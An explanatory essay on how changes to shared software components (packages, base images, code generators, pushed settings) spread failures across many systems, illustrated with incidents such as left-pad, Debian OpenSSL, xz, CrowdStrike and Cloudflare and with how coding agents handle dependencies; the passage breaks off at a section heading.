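# Coding agents, shared dependencies and failures that hit many systems at once

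## How does one change to a shared component reach many systems?

Most programs consist largely of code that somebody else wrote. A team building a web shop writes the code specific to the shop and uses existing software for the rest, such as a library for handling dates, another for accessing the database, and an operating system. Software that a program needs in order to build or run is called a dependency, and dependencies can have their own dependencies. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of dom-typer, a JavaScript package that depends directly on @babel/polyfill. That package depends on regenerator-runtime, so everyone who installs dom-typer also installs regenerator-runtime. A dependency of a dependency, like regenerator-runtime here, is called a transitive dependency.

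Developers download most such packages from a registry, a public store with a command-line tool for installing from it. npm is the registry (and the tool) for JavaScript, and PyPI is the registry for Python. Programs that use the same package also share its mistakes. The same is true of any shared dependency, meaning any component that many systems get from one source. Besides packages, shared dependencies include packaged operating systems, tools that generate code and centrally distributed settings.

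Coding agents now make some of the changes to these components. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and proposes or makes changes with little step-by-step direction. If someone asks it to move a service to a new database driver, for example, it edits the files, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes that colleagues and automated checks review before anyone merges it. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* that agents doing ordinary work like this also add, remove and update packages. Dependency bots (Dependabot and Renovate are the best known) are older, simpler tools that follow fixed rules and open pull requests to update version numbers.

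A fleet is all the services, machines or repositories that one organisation or supplier can change together. The music-streaming company Spotify, for instance, runs thousands of software components with about 60 million lines of production code in total. The blast radius of a faulty change is the set of systems and users it can harm. In *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability*, Niu, Azhar and colleagues (2026) in effect calculated a blast radius in Bioconductor, a collection of 2,030 packages for biologists. When they deleted a single link, the dependence of the package rtracklayer on the package GenomicAlignments, 442 packages, more than a fifth of the collection, could no longer meet their own requirements. That figure counts every package the fault can reach if nobody repairs or replaces anything, and probably far fewer would stay broken. A canary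 is a small part of a fleet, say ten servers out of a thousand, that receives a change first while engineers watch it for harm.

Suppose a company's coding agent is asked to make a slow service give up sooner on requests that hang. The agent edits the HTTP client, code shared across the company that lets one program request data from another over the network, and lowers its default timeout from thirty seconds to three. The tests pass because the test server answers in milliseconds. But some of the company's services call a reporting database that takes ten seconds to reply, and with the new default all those calls fail. The edit could reach those services by four routes, all in everyday use, and a person's mistake could spread just as easily by the same routes.

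### A new package version

If the HTTP client is a package, the agent opens a pull request in the client's repository, and a maintainer merges it and publishes version 4.2.1 to the registry. No other program has changed yet. Two files in each project that uses the client determine what happens next.

A project's manifest lists the dependencies it accepts and the range of versions allowed for each. In npm, the manifest is a file named package.json. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) shows the main options in one such file. The entry "^8.3.5" accepts any version from 8.3.5 up to, but not including, 9.0.0. Programmers call this floating because the installed version changes as new ones appear. The entry "7.5.4" is pinned, meaning it accepts only that version. When a developer adds a dependency, npm writes a floating range by default. This default relies on semantic versioning,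 a convention under which publishers raise the first number for changes that break existing users' software, the middle number for new features and the last for fixes. But publishers have to guess whether a change will break anyone's software. For example, a maintainer could reasonably release a shorter timeout as a fix, because it changes no function's name or arguments.

The other file, the lockfile, records the exact version the tool chose for every package, including transitive dependencies. npm's documentation strongly recommends storing it with the source code so that colleagues, build servers and deployments all install the same versions.

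A project that allows a range of versions and has no lockfile gets version 4.2.1 the next time anyone installs it on a clean machine, which may be minutes later if automated builds run all day. A project with a lockfile stays on 4.2.0 until somebody regenerates the file. A dependency bot very often does this by opening a pull request that changes a few lines. The project's tests run, and a developer merges the change, which may happen the same afternoon or three months later.

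Several people can stop the bad timeout from spreading. The client's maintainers can reject the pull request, or publish a corrected version after complaints arrive. Each project's owner can decline the update. The maintainer of an intermediate package can hold the client at 4.2.0, which protects the programs that depend on that package unless they also get the client some other way. *weekend at bernies* (2026), a survey of abandoned packages, describes a drawback of this protection: if the maintainer later abandons the package, the same version restriction keeps everyone downstream from receiving security fixes, and nobody is left to change it.

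Pinning dependencies to exact versions slows this route less than one might expect. A study by He and colleagues simulated what would have happened over a year if 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other GitHub repositories had each pinned all their direct dependencies. The median number of floating links, which accept a range of versions, fell only from 65 to 60 across a project's whole dependency graph. The median repository has 11 direct production dependencies and 150 transitive ones, and its owner sets version ranges for only the 11. In graphs of more than about 498 dependencies, pinning increased the number of floating links. Conflicting pins force npm to install several versions of the same package, each with floating dependencies of its own. This increase is specific to npm. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, and the researchers expect pinning to help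 a little there but cause more conflicts. The study was concerned with malicious releases and counted floating links, not breakages, but accidental bugs spread through the same links.

A lockfile fixes the version of every package in the dependency graph, so He and colleagues recommend it to application developers. However, only 44% of the GitHub repositories in their sample had stored one, and a package's lockfile does not apply to the programs that use the package. Regenerating a lockfile also allows floating version ranges to resolve to newer releases again.

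Automatic merging removes most of the remaining delay, because an update that passes a project's tests goes in without anyone looking at it. Spotify reported in 2023 that its automation made about 7,500 changes a week across the company's repositories and merged 75% of them automatically. When each team updated in its own time, a new version of the company's internal service framework took around 200 days to reach 70% of backend services. With the automation, it took less than seven. Spotify acknowledges that component owners lost the chance to see such a change before it goes live. The speed also helps with urgent fixes, and a patch for a well-known vulnerability in the logging library Log4j reached 80% of Spotify's production backend services within nine hours. The three-second timeout could have spread just as fast if it had passed the same tests.

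### A rebuilt base image behind an unchanged tag

Many services run from a container image, a bundle that holds a program together with everything it needs. Teams rarely assemble one from nothing. They start from a base image, a packaged operating system with common libraries already in place, and add their own program on top. The images for the programming languages Go and Java are typical: Ecosyste.ms' *Critical Open Source Packages*, an index of heavily used components, shows more than two billion downloads for each. (It also shows that the Java one, openjdk, had gone about three years without a release.)

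A service's build file names its base image in a single line, usually by a tag such as golang:1.23. The publisher can rebuild the image and move the tag to the new build, and good publishers do this regularly to deliver security fixes.

If the HTTP client is part of the company's own base image, the agent edits the recipe for that image, the platform team's build server produces a new image, and the tag moves to it. The next time a service builds on a machine that fetches the current image, it picks up the three-second timeout. The build file, manifest and lockfile in the service's repository stay the same, and there is no pull request. An engineer who compares Monday's working release with Tuesday's broken one will see identical source code, which makes the cause hard to find.

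This leaves fewer people who can object to a change. The image's publishers can stop it before they move the tag. After that, a service's owner has nothing to review, and only tests and any deployment checks can stop it. The owner can control when to update by replacing the tag with the image's digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents. The build then fetches that exact image, without any later security fixes, until someone changes the digest. A dependency bot can propose each new digest in a pull request, which can be merged automatically, much as with a pinned package.

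With a floating tag, services pick up a new image when they next rebuild, with no change to merge, so the speed of spread depends on how often they rebuild. Spotify rebuilds and redeploys more than 75% of its production environment from source every week to keep old services from decaying. A company that rebuilt this often and used floating tags would have a bad image in most of its services within days. A service last rebuilt in spring would avoid the bad timeout, but it would also lack every fix made since then.

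### A changed code generator

Generated code is source files or other artefacts that a tool produces from a template or specification. Developers often describe a service's requests and replies once, in a specification file, and have a generator write the matching client code in Java, Python and Go. Suppose the timeout is a line in the generator's template. The agent changes that line, the generator's tests pass, and the maintainers release a new version. A script then runs the new generator in, say, 400 repositories and opens a pull request in each with the rewritten files.

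The 400 owners can now stop the change, as can the generator's maintainers, but this adds less protection than it might seem to, because the change is easy to miss. The rewritten files are long, a header usually warns readers not to edit them by hand, and code-review sites such as GitHub can hide their contents. The changed default may be one line among thousands, and the reasoning behind it is in another repository, in a pull request the owners never saw. If the teams have switched on automatic merging for regenerated files, only the tests check the change before it is merged.

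A repository that pins the generator's version keeps its old client until someone raises that version. Some builds fetch the latest generator and regenerate the files each time, without storing them. This is another form of floating version, and a change to the generator leaves as little trace in the repository as a moved image tag does.

Unlike a package, stored output leaves a separate copy of the faulty line in each repository, so withdrawing the generator release does not fix the existing copies. Someone has to run the corrected generator, merge the result and deploy it for each of the 400 repositories. A repository whose owners have moved to other work may keep the short timeout for years.

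### Configuration pushed to running machines

Programs also read settings while they run, such as a timeout, a list of blocked addresses, or a switch that turns a feature on for some customers. Large organisations often keep these in a central store and send new values from there to every machine that needs them. If the timeout is in such a store, the agent can change it from 30 to 3 there. Once a colleague approves the edit, or a rule lets it through unread, running machines pick up the new value within seconds or minutes, without anyone rebuilding, reinstalling or restarting anything.

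The reviewer, whoever wrote the store's automatic checks, and the operators of the distribution system can stop the change, but only before or during its distribution. The operators can send the new value to a canary before the other systems. An automatic check that rejects malformed values will not catch this change, because 3 is a valid number of seconds. The owners of the receiving services usually have no say. When a supplier pushes settings to its customers' machines, as in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, the machines' owners may have no say either.

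Pinning is uncommon on this route because the route exists so that operators can block an attack or switch off a broken feature at once. A team can hold a service at a fixed version of its settings, but the service then misses emergency changes too. Merging a change automatically is close to deploying it automatically, because there is no lockfile or build to delay it. Reverting a change is just as quick, provided the machines still work well enough to fetch the old value.

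### How much depends on how little

The danger of any of these routes depends on how many systems draw on the same source. Researchers have measured this for package registries and consistently found that a few packages have a very large share of the dependents. In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) mapped the 676,539 npm packages in their April 2018 data and counted how many others depended on each one, directly or transitively. The five packages with the most dependents each had between 134,774 and 166,086, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the registry. Installing a typical package also installed about 80 others. Publishing rights were concentrated too, with twenty maintainer accounts together reaching more than half of all packages through the packages they controlled.

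Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, studied 718,750 Python packages collected from PyPI in February 2026. They gave each package a maintenance score from 0 to 10, modelled that score rising to 10 or falling to 0, and multiplied the change by the number of packages that depend on it, including the package itself. About 80% of the total effect came from 730 packages, or 0.10% of the registry, and one individual owns the repository behind 311 of them. A great deal of the registry therefore depends on a very short list of packages. This does not mean that a fault in those 730 would break 80% of Python software. Nor does it show that concentration has grown since 2018, because the npm study covered a different registry and counted dependents, while this one adds up modelled changes in upkeep.

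Known vulnerabilities are concentrated in a similar way. Robinson and colleagues traced 1,515 published vulnerabilities through the dependencies of about 1.08 million npm packages and found that the 23 most frequent accounted for half of all cases. The packages at the base of dependency chains are often tiny. *weekend at bernies* lists unmaintained npm utilities, including fast-deep-equal and utils-merge, that each have three to five million dependent repositories.

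These figures all describe public registries. Dependence can be even more concentrated inside a company, where every service may use the same base image, code generator or settings store.

### Why the average failure rate hides the danger

Concentration changes the pattern of failures even where it leaves their average number alone. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each system failed independently. A short formula gives the size of the effect. Take N systems, each of which fails in a given week with probability p. The expected number of failures is Np, whatever the systems have in common. The variance, which measures how widely the weekly count scatters around that average, is

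Var = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between any two systems: 0 if they fail independently, 1 if they always fail together. The formula comes from adding up two kinds of terms. Each system contributes its own variance, p(1−p), and there are N of those. Each ordered pair of systems contributes a covariance, ρp(1−p), and there are N(N−1) of those. With a thousand systems the pairs number almost a million, which is why even a modest ρ swamps everything else.

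Let N be 1,000 and p be 0.01. The table gives the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) for three values of ρ. Because ρ alone does not determine the odds of the worst case, for the last column suppose that in a fraction ρ of weeks all the systems take one common update, which breaks either all of them or none, and that in the other weeks each system takes its own update. Every update has a 1% chance of being bad.

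| Correlation ρ | Average failures per week | Standard deviation | Chance that all 1,000 fail in the same week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | about 3 | effectively zero (1 in 10 to the power 2,000) |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 32 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | about 99 | 1 in 100 |

At ρ = 0, nearly every week brings between four and sixteen failures, which a small repair crew can handle. At ρ = 1, all the systems fail together in one week out of a hundred on average, and none fail in the other weeks. Both fleets have the same long-run failure rate of 1%. Over a short period, the fragile fleet (ρ = 1) will probably look better, because it has about a 59% chance of going a whole year without a failure.

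A thousand failures at once do far more harm than ten failures a week for a hundred weeks, so the average number of failures is not a fair guide to the harm. When ten of 1,000 servers fail, the other 990 take over their work and engineers can copy a healthy machine. Neither is possible when all 1,000 fail. Backups lose their value for the same reason. Two independent systems with p = 0.01 are both down in one week out of 10,000. At ρ = 0.1 the chance is about eleven times as high, and at ρ = 1 the two systems always fail together, so the backup gives no protection.

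A bigger fleet does not remove this variation either. With 100,000 independent systems, the standard deviation shrinks to about 3% of the average, but at ρ = 0.1 it stays at more than three times the average however many systems are added. The 0.1 is only an illustration, and the true value depends on how a fleet's owners run it. Floating versions, shared images and automatic merging raise ρ because they put the same change into many systems in the same week. Pinned versions that teams update at different times lower it.

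## What have past failures of shared components shown?

Between 2006 and 2026, at least seven failures of shared components caused substantial damage and were documented well enough to show step by step what went wrong. They spread through packages, images and pushed settings, the same routes a coding agent's edit would take. They differed most in how the harm ended. In two cases, someone restored the old version and nearly everything recovered within hours, while in others faulty copies stayed in use for years after the correction.

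### Left-pad and Cloudflare: the old version came back

Pinning a dependency to one version usually protects a project from other people's changes, but in March 2016 it delayed a repair. left-pad was an npm package with a single 11-line function, according to InfoQ's *NPM was Broken for 2.5 Hours* (2016). The function adds characters to the left of a piece of text until it reaches a given length. Its author, Azer Koçulu, also owned a package named kik, and the messaging company Kik wanted the name. When npm sided with the company, Koçulu removed kik and 272 other packages, including left-pad, from the registry.

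According to the account npm published that week, the failures began shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time on 22 March, at hundreds a minute. Many thousands of projects depended on left-pad, often without their owners having chosen it. Babel, a tool that translates new JavaScript into older forms, and the text editor Atom both got it through a package called line-numbers. Programs that were already running kept working, but anyone who tried to install or build one from scratch got an error. The deletion was possible because npm let authors delete their packages without restriction.

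Another developer, Cameron Westland, published an identical left-pad within ten minutes, but he had to use a new version number, 1.0.0, and the package line-numbers required exactly 0.0.3. The errors continued until npm's staff restored 0.0.3 from a backup, which they had never done before. By their count, the disruption lasted two and a half hours.

The following week npm changed its rules on deleting packages. Authors could still delete a version themselves for 24 hours. After that they had to ask support staff, who would refuse if the deletion would break other people's installs. If a package was deleted completely, npm put a placeholder under its name so that nobody hostile could claim it. npm could check for dependencies only in projects it could see, and one of its examples was a consultancy whose private applications relied on a package with no published dependents. By January 2020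 the limit was 72 hours and deletion had become the most common support request, so npm (2020) let authors delete older versions themselves if the package met certain criteria. For other cases npm offers deprecation, which warns people against using a package but leaves their builds working.

Engineers also ended Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 by restoring an old file, though they needed almost three hours to work out which one. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, speeding it up and filtering out attacks. One of its filters scores each request by how likely it is to come from an automated program. The scoring model reads a list of traits called a feature file. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent the result to every machine in its network so that the filter could keep up with the people who run hostile bots, who change tactics quickly.

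Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC, according to the company's account published the same day (Cloudflare, 2025). A query used to build a file of features requested the columns of a table without specifying which database the table was in. With the new permissions, it also listed the columns of the table's underlying copy, which doubled the size of the file. The program that read the file had room for 200 features, well above the 60 or so in normal use, but it had no way to continue if a file went over that limit. It crashed, and people trying to reach customers' websites saw error pages.

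The permission change was being rolled out gradually, which made the fault harder to find. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so the query that ran every five minutes produced a good file or a bad one depending on where it ran, and each file went to the whole network at once. As a result, the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down at the same time.

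An automated test caught the errors at 11:31, three minutes after they began to reach customers. Engineers stopped distributing new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 a good file was in place and most traffic was flowing. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare did not say how many websites were affected, but called it the company's worst outage since 2019 and the only one in that time to stop most of its core traffic. Some customers were still on an older version of the program, which produced no errors but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people.

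Cloudflare promised to check files it generated itself as strictly as files from customers, and to add more switches for turning features off everywhere. Seventeen days later, on 5 December, another change to a global setting caused a second worldwide outage. In 2026 Cloudflare reported that it had finished a larger set of repairs. It now releases most settings in stages and rolls them back automatically if the machines' health declines. A machine that cannot read a new file keeps using the last good one, or lets traffic through unscored if it has none. Cloudflare also uses its own products to reach its systems, so it built backup access to 18 services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 staff.

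As one of its remedies, Cloudflare has AI systems review every code change against a set of written rules and send any apparent breach to a person. One rule bans the programming shortcut that crashed the machines in November. Cloudflare believes the rules would have stopped both outages before the code was merged. That may be true for the line that crashed, but engineers wrote the rule after they knew which line it was.

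### CrowdStrike: a quick correction that most broken machines could not receive

In July 2024, CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, faster than Cloudflare withdrew its own, but the repairs took more than a week. CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, includes a sensor that runs on customers' computers. The sensor works partly inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine.

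CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent out small files of detection patterns faster, without stages, and customers could not delay them. Companies that had held their sensors back a version therefore still got the bad patterns.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crashes to a mismatch in the number of input fields. A sensor version released in February could match patterns against the messages that Windows programs send each other. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This caused no problems for almost five months because every pattern used in testing, and all four sent to customers in March and April, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts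 anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required that value. The sensor read past the end of its list into unrelated memory, and Windows crashed.

Such a fault is called a latent defect because it is already in production but causes no harm until particular conditions arise. Several checks could have found this one. A validator compared each new pattern with the feature's definition, which also had 21 fields, so the patterns looked correct. A stress test in March had passed, but it again used a wildcard. CrowdStrike did not run the July patterns through the sensor's own interpreter before releasing them, partly because the earlier ones had caused no trouble.

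CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it with a corrected one at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Only Windows machines that were online between those times could receive the faulty file. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was much greater than that share would suggest because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

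A machine that crashes every time it starts may never stay online long enough to download a correction. Some machines recovered after a restart. Someone had to start each of the others in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand, and if the disk was encrypted, they might need a recovery key first. For a server in the cloud, engineers could detach its disk, connect it to a healthy server, delete the file and put the disk back. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By 24 July more than 97% of the usual number of sensors were online, and by 29 July about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation.

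Afterwards the company made its build tools count the fields, added a check that stops the sensor reading past the end of the list, and wrote tests that use a real value in every field. Patterns now go to a canary first and then to larger and larger groups, with a wait at each step, and customers can choose when to take them. The check on the list would have prevented the crash whatever was in the file. A canary would have limited the damage even if nobody knew about the miscount, because affected machines crashed the next time Windows reported a message of the relevant kind.

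### Debian's keys and the xz backdoor: copies that outlived the correction

In 2006, the Linux distribution Debian broke the random number generator in its copy of OpenSSL, but nothing crashed. Many programs use the OpenSSL library for encryption, including to generate keys, which are safe only if nobody can guess them. Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, had been reporting that OpenSSL read memory before anything had been written to it. A Debian maintainer asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing the two lines responsible, received an encouraging answer, and removed them.

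One of those lines also fed nearly all the real randomness into the generator. Without it, the only thing that varied between runs was the process ID, the number the operating system gives each running program, which had at most 32,768 possible values. This left only about 32,768 possible keys for any given key type and length on a given kind of processor, few enough for an attacker to compute them all in advance. A guessable key still encrypts and decrypts messages correctly, so testing that would not reveal the problem. Someone would have to compare many keys from many machines to notice that they repeated.

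Debian uploaded the first affected version in September 2006. It spread over the following months through ordinary updates and releases of Debian, Ubuntu and other systems built on Debian. Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, found the fault, and Debian announced it on 13 May 2008, about twenty months after the upload. Nobody knows how many machines made keys in that time.

Installing the corrected library took minutes but did not fix existing keys, so Debian told users to replace every key they had made with the faulty version. It also published lists of the guessable keys and changed its remote-login software to refuse them. By then, people had copied many of those keys to machines that never ran Debian. Similarly, fixing a faulty code generator does not remove its earlier output from repositories. In *When Private Keys Are Public* (2009), Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues describe daily scans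 of more than 50,000 web servers, which began four days after the announcement and found 751 with guessable keys. Of the servers vulnerable at the start, 30% were still vulnerable almost six months later. Some companies that issue security certificates continued to approve guessable keys. In 2024, the security researcher Hanno Böck found hundreds of internet domains still using such keys to sign outgoing email.

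xz is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent two years earning the project's trust, became a maintainer, and then added a hidden backdoor that could let the holder of a secret key into other people's machines. Two versions with the backdoor came out in 2024, 5.6.0 in late February and 5.6.1 on 9 March, according to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024).

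The xz backdoor would have been hard to find by reviewing the source code. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, showed that most of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as damaged test files. The script that activated it appeared only in the release archives that distributions download to build their packages. The backdoor targeted SSH, the usual program for logging in to a server remotely. SSH does not itself use xz, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it to report its status to systemd, which starts and supervises other programs, and systemd's library uses xz. This made xz a transitive dependency of SSH on those distributions, although SSH's developers had never chosen it.

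Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed that failed SSH logins on a test machine took 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, the tool whose warnings a Debian maintainer had silenced in 2006. The attackers had seen the errors too and tried to remove them in the second version. Freund reported the backdoor on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release. Few distributions had adopted either version by then, and most of those were still testing it. Debian quickly went back to an older release of xz, and the remaining maintainer published a clean version that May.

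The faulty packages remained in container images more than a year later. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reported 12 Debian images with the backdoor on Docker Hub, the largest public store of images. Other publishers had built images on these, bringing the total to more than 35. The infected version was still the newest one available for four of the derived images. Binarly sells tools for finding such code, but its count is probably low because it searched only Debian-based images in a small part of Docker Hub, which has nearly 12 million repositories.

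Binarly asked Debian to remove the 12 images. Debian declined because they were out of date anyway, according to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*. Binarly accepts that the danger to users is limited, because an attacker would need the secret key and network access to a container that was running SSH. Keeping old images also prevents failures in builds that name an exact digest, like the project failures in 2016 when left-pad was removed. But naming an exact digest can also keep a known backdoor in place indefinitely.

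### Chalk, debug and Optimizely: attackers with the owner's access

On 8 September 2025, attackers tricked Josh Junon, who maintained several npm packages, into giving them his login. He followed a link in an email that looked like a security notice from npm and entered his details on a copy of npm's website. His packages included chalk (which colours text in command-line programs), debug (which prints messages for developers) and several similar tools. The attackers used his login to publish malicious versions of 18 packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. The added code ran in web browsers and replaced the addresses in cryptocurrency payments with the attackers' own.

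npm treated the malicious versions as valid releases from the rightful account and published them without further checks. Projects that accepted a range of versions and had no lockfile downloaded them at the next install. The security firm Aikido warned about them soon afterwards. Some developers had already noticed failing builds, because the malicious code called a function missing from older versions of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Most of the bad versions were gone after about two hours. The cloud-security firm Wiz estimated that in this time the code had reached one in ten of the cloud environments it could observe. Estimates of the money stolen ranged from tens of dollars to around a thousand. Even after the bad versions were removed, sites that had built the code into their pages had to rebuild and republish them.

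Later that month, a self-copying program spread through other npm packages, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced stricter publishing rules. It said it would phase out long-lived access tokens and move maintainers from login codes, which a fake website can collect, to hardware keys and similar methods that do not work on a fake one.

A lockfile protected any project that did not update during those two hours, but Optimizely's customers had no equivalent protection in November 2026. Optimizely sells a tool for comparing versions of a web page. The customer adds one line to its website, and each visitor's browser then loads the current version of a script directly from Optimizely. On the evening of 16 November, Helme (2026) reported in *World's Largest Brands Infected With Malware Via Optimizely* that malicious code had reached visitors to the websites of 178 organisations this way that day,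 including the BBC, Zoom, HSBC and Optimizely itself. The code stole payment details and cryptocurrency, and attacked older iPhones.

The attackers had written to a field where each customer can store code to run on every page. Nothing changed on the customers' own servers, and the script still came from an address they trusted. Helme first saw the code on the BBC's site at 04:21 UTC. At 20:56 it was in 169 of the 188 scripts known to have carried it, and an hour later it was in only one. At least one customer's script was free of the code at one point earlier in the day and was then infected again. Helme works for Report URI, which sells monitoring for this kind of attack. But Greig (2026) reported in *Website management platform Optimizely confirms hackers put malicious code into customer sites* that Optimizely had confirmed the main findings in a technical advisory.

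Helme could not tell how the attackers had got in. *Optimizely Says Attacker Used A Signup Flaw To Inject Malware* (Southern, 2026) reports that Optimizely later attributed the breach to a flaw in its signup process. The company fixed the flaw, deleted the code, ended active sessions and reset the affected accounts. It also said it had added protection against malicious code in what it delivers.

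Website owners had one defence of their own, a content security policy, which is a list sent with each page of the addresses from which the browser may load code. Krebs (2026), in *Attackers Used Optimizely to A/B Test Malware on Top Websites*, cited Report URI's count that 68 of the affected sites had no policy, 50 had one that permitted both the malicious code and the theft, and only 24 had one that blocked the code completely. Known cryptocurrency losses came to about $7,500, and the attackers also stole an unknown number of payment cards.

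### How the incidents compare

| Incident | Route | Accident or attack | Speed of spread | Ease of rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad, 2016 | Package removed from a registry | Deliberate removal in a dispute, not an attack on users | Immediate for new installs | Easy, once npm restored the exact version |
| Debian OpenSSL, 2006–2008 | Operating-system package, then the keys it generated | Accident | Months | Easy for the library; users had to replace the keys one by one |
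| xz, 2024 | Package release, then base images | Attack | Weeks, mostly into test versions | Easy for packages; infected images still public in 2025 |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Pushed configuration | Accident | 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes | Hard; many machines needed repair by hand |
| chalk and debug, 2025 | New package versions | Attack | Within two hours | Easy on npm; affected sites had to rebuild |
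| Cloudflare, 2025 | Pushed configuration | Accident | Minutes | Easy, once engineers had found the cause |
| Optimizely, 2026 | Script loaded live from the supplier | Attack | Next page load after each script was altered | Easy, though at least one script was infected again |

Debian's change spread the most slowly and did harm for the longest. When a failure stopped machines or builds, people noticed within minutes and spent the remaining time diagnosing and repairing it. Debian's guessable keys went unnoticed for twenty months because everything appeared to work. The xz backdoor might have lasted as long if it had been half a second faster, and the chalk and debug attack was also discovered partly because the attackers made a programming error. Such luck is a poor safeguard, and it helps only when a change disturbs something people happen to be watching.

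Each of the three accidents also got past a precaution. Debian's maintainer asked the OpenSSL developers before making the change. CrowdStrike validated the pattern, but against a definition with the wrong count. Cloudflare had a sensible limit on memory use, but the way the program enforced it caused the crash. The changes were also small: two lines of code, one detection pattern, and a change to database permissions. A reviewer who judged risk by the length of the edit would have approved all three.

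Testing an update on a canary is less reliable against attacks than against accidents. An accidental fault behaves the same way on a canary as anywhere else if the canary meets the same conditions, but an attacker can write code that stays inactive where someone may be watching. The xz backdoor, for example, checked for signs of debugging tools before it acted.

These cases are a poor guide to how often shared components fail. They are famous because they went badly, and nobody has published a matching count of the changes that went well. CrowdStrike routinely sent out such patterns, so a single disaster is weak evidence of how likely the next pattern is to fail.

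### What can be inferred about coding agents

No published account attributes any of the seven failures to a coding agent. Debian's error and the left-pad removal happened before such agents existed. The xz attack began with a false identity, and the chalk attack with a stolen login. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare described their faults in detail without mentioning an agent, but neither explained how all of the faulty code was written.

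For more recent failures, the lack of any mention of AI is weaker evidence that it wasn't involved. Breck-McKye (2026), in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level*, points out that companies such as Microsoft, whose online services failed worldwide that November, do not disclose whether they built the broken systems with AI. Many people now assume that they did. Koebler (2026), in *Everything*, wrote during the same run of outages that the cause is often neither a hack nor explicitly related to AI. AI may also help attackers. Helme told Krebs that writing a malicious script is no longer an obstacle for them, though he did not say that AI wrote the one at Optimizely.

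The old failures are still informative because the same systems would have passed on the faulty changes no matter who wrote them. If an agent had written the pattern with a real value in the 21st field, CrowdStrike's validator would still have passed it, and the same 8.5 million machines would have crashed. Debian's mistake is the closest match to the work agents do now. "Make these warnings go away" is an ordinary request, and if an agent had deleted the two lines, the warnings would have stopped and the tests would have passed. Today's agents might not delete them, since their training data may well include accounts of this bug.

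The number of changes matters too. Suppose one in 10,000 changes to a shared component causes a failure across the whole fleet. A company that makes 1,000 such changes a year can expect one failure a decade. If agents raise that to 10,000 equally risky changes a year, the company can expect one failure a year. To stay at one a decade, it would need better code or better checks that make each change a tenth as likely to cause such a failure. Agents could help with both, and Cloudflare already relies on AI reviewers for the checks. The seven incidents don't show whether an agent's change is more or less risky than a person's.

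## How do coding agents change dependencies, and how often do they choose badly?

Researchers have studied how agents handle dependencies by counting the dependency changes agents made in public repositories and by giving agents test tasks. Both methods measure ordinary mistakes in single projects, such as choosing a version with a known security hole, and neither measures failures across a fleet. But the same mistake in a base image or a popular package would reach every project that uses that image or package.

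### How an agent comes to change a dependency

Coding agents often change a project's dependencies without being asked to. For example, a developer might tell an agent to let customers download their invoices as PDFs, and the agent adds an existing PDF library to the manifest to do it. The agent can edit the manifest directly, using a version number from its training data, or run a command such as npm install, which looks up the newest version in the registry and records it.

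Agents also edit the files that build and deploy a program. If the PDF library needs fonts that the container image lacks, the agent may add an install command to the Dockerfile (the image's build file) or switch to another base image. It may also edit the project's workflow files, which define how a service such as GitHub Actions builds and tests the code. Workflow files have dependencies too, because they use ready-made steps, called actions, that other people publish.

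Since April 2026, developers have also been able to assign Dependabot security alerts to Copilot, Claude or Codex, according to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation*. Dependabot raises an alert when a project depends on a package version with a published vulnerability. The assigned agent reads the advisory and the code that uses the package, opens a draft pull request, and tries to repair any tests that the update breaks. A developer can assign the same alert to several agents and compare their drafts. GitHub warns that the fixes can be incomplete or cause new problems, and tells users to review them.

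Dependabot's fixed rules are enough for the simpler alerts, which only require updating to the nearest version that contains the fix. It proposes the same change every time for the same project and registry, and its developers can correct a faulty rule. Unlike Dependabot, a coding agent can rewrite code that the new version breaks. It can also go back to an older version when attackers have taken over a package and no clean release exists yet. However, agents are less predictable, because the same request may produce a different change on the next run.

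Agents and update bots also differ in timing. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, point out that an update bot works only on code that developers have already pushed to the repository. An agent writes a version into the manifest and immediately builds and runs code that uses it, often before anyone has reviewed the choice.

### Versions with known vulnerabilities

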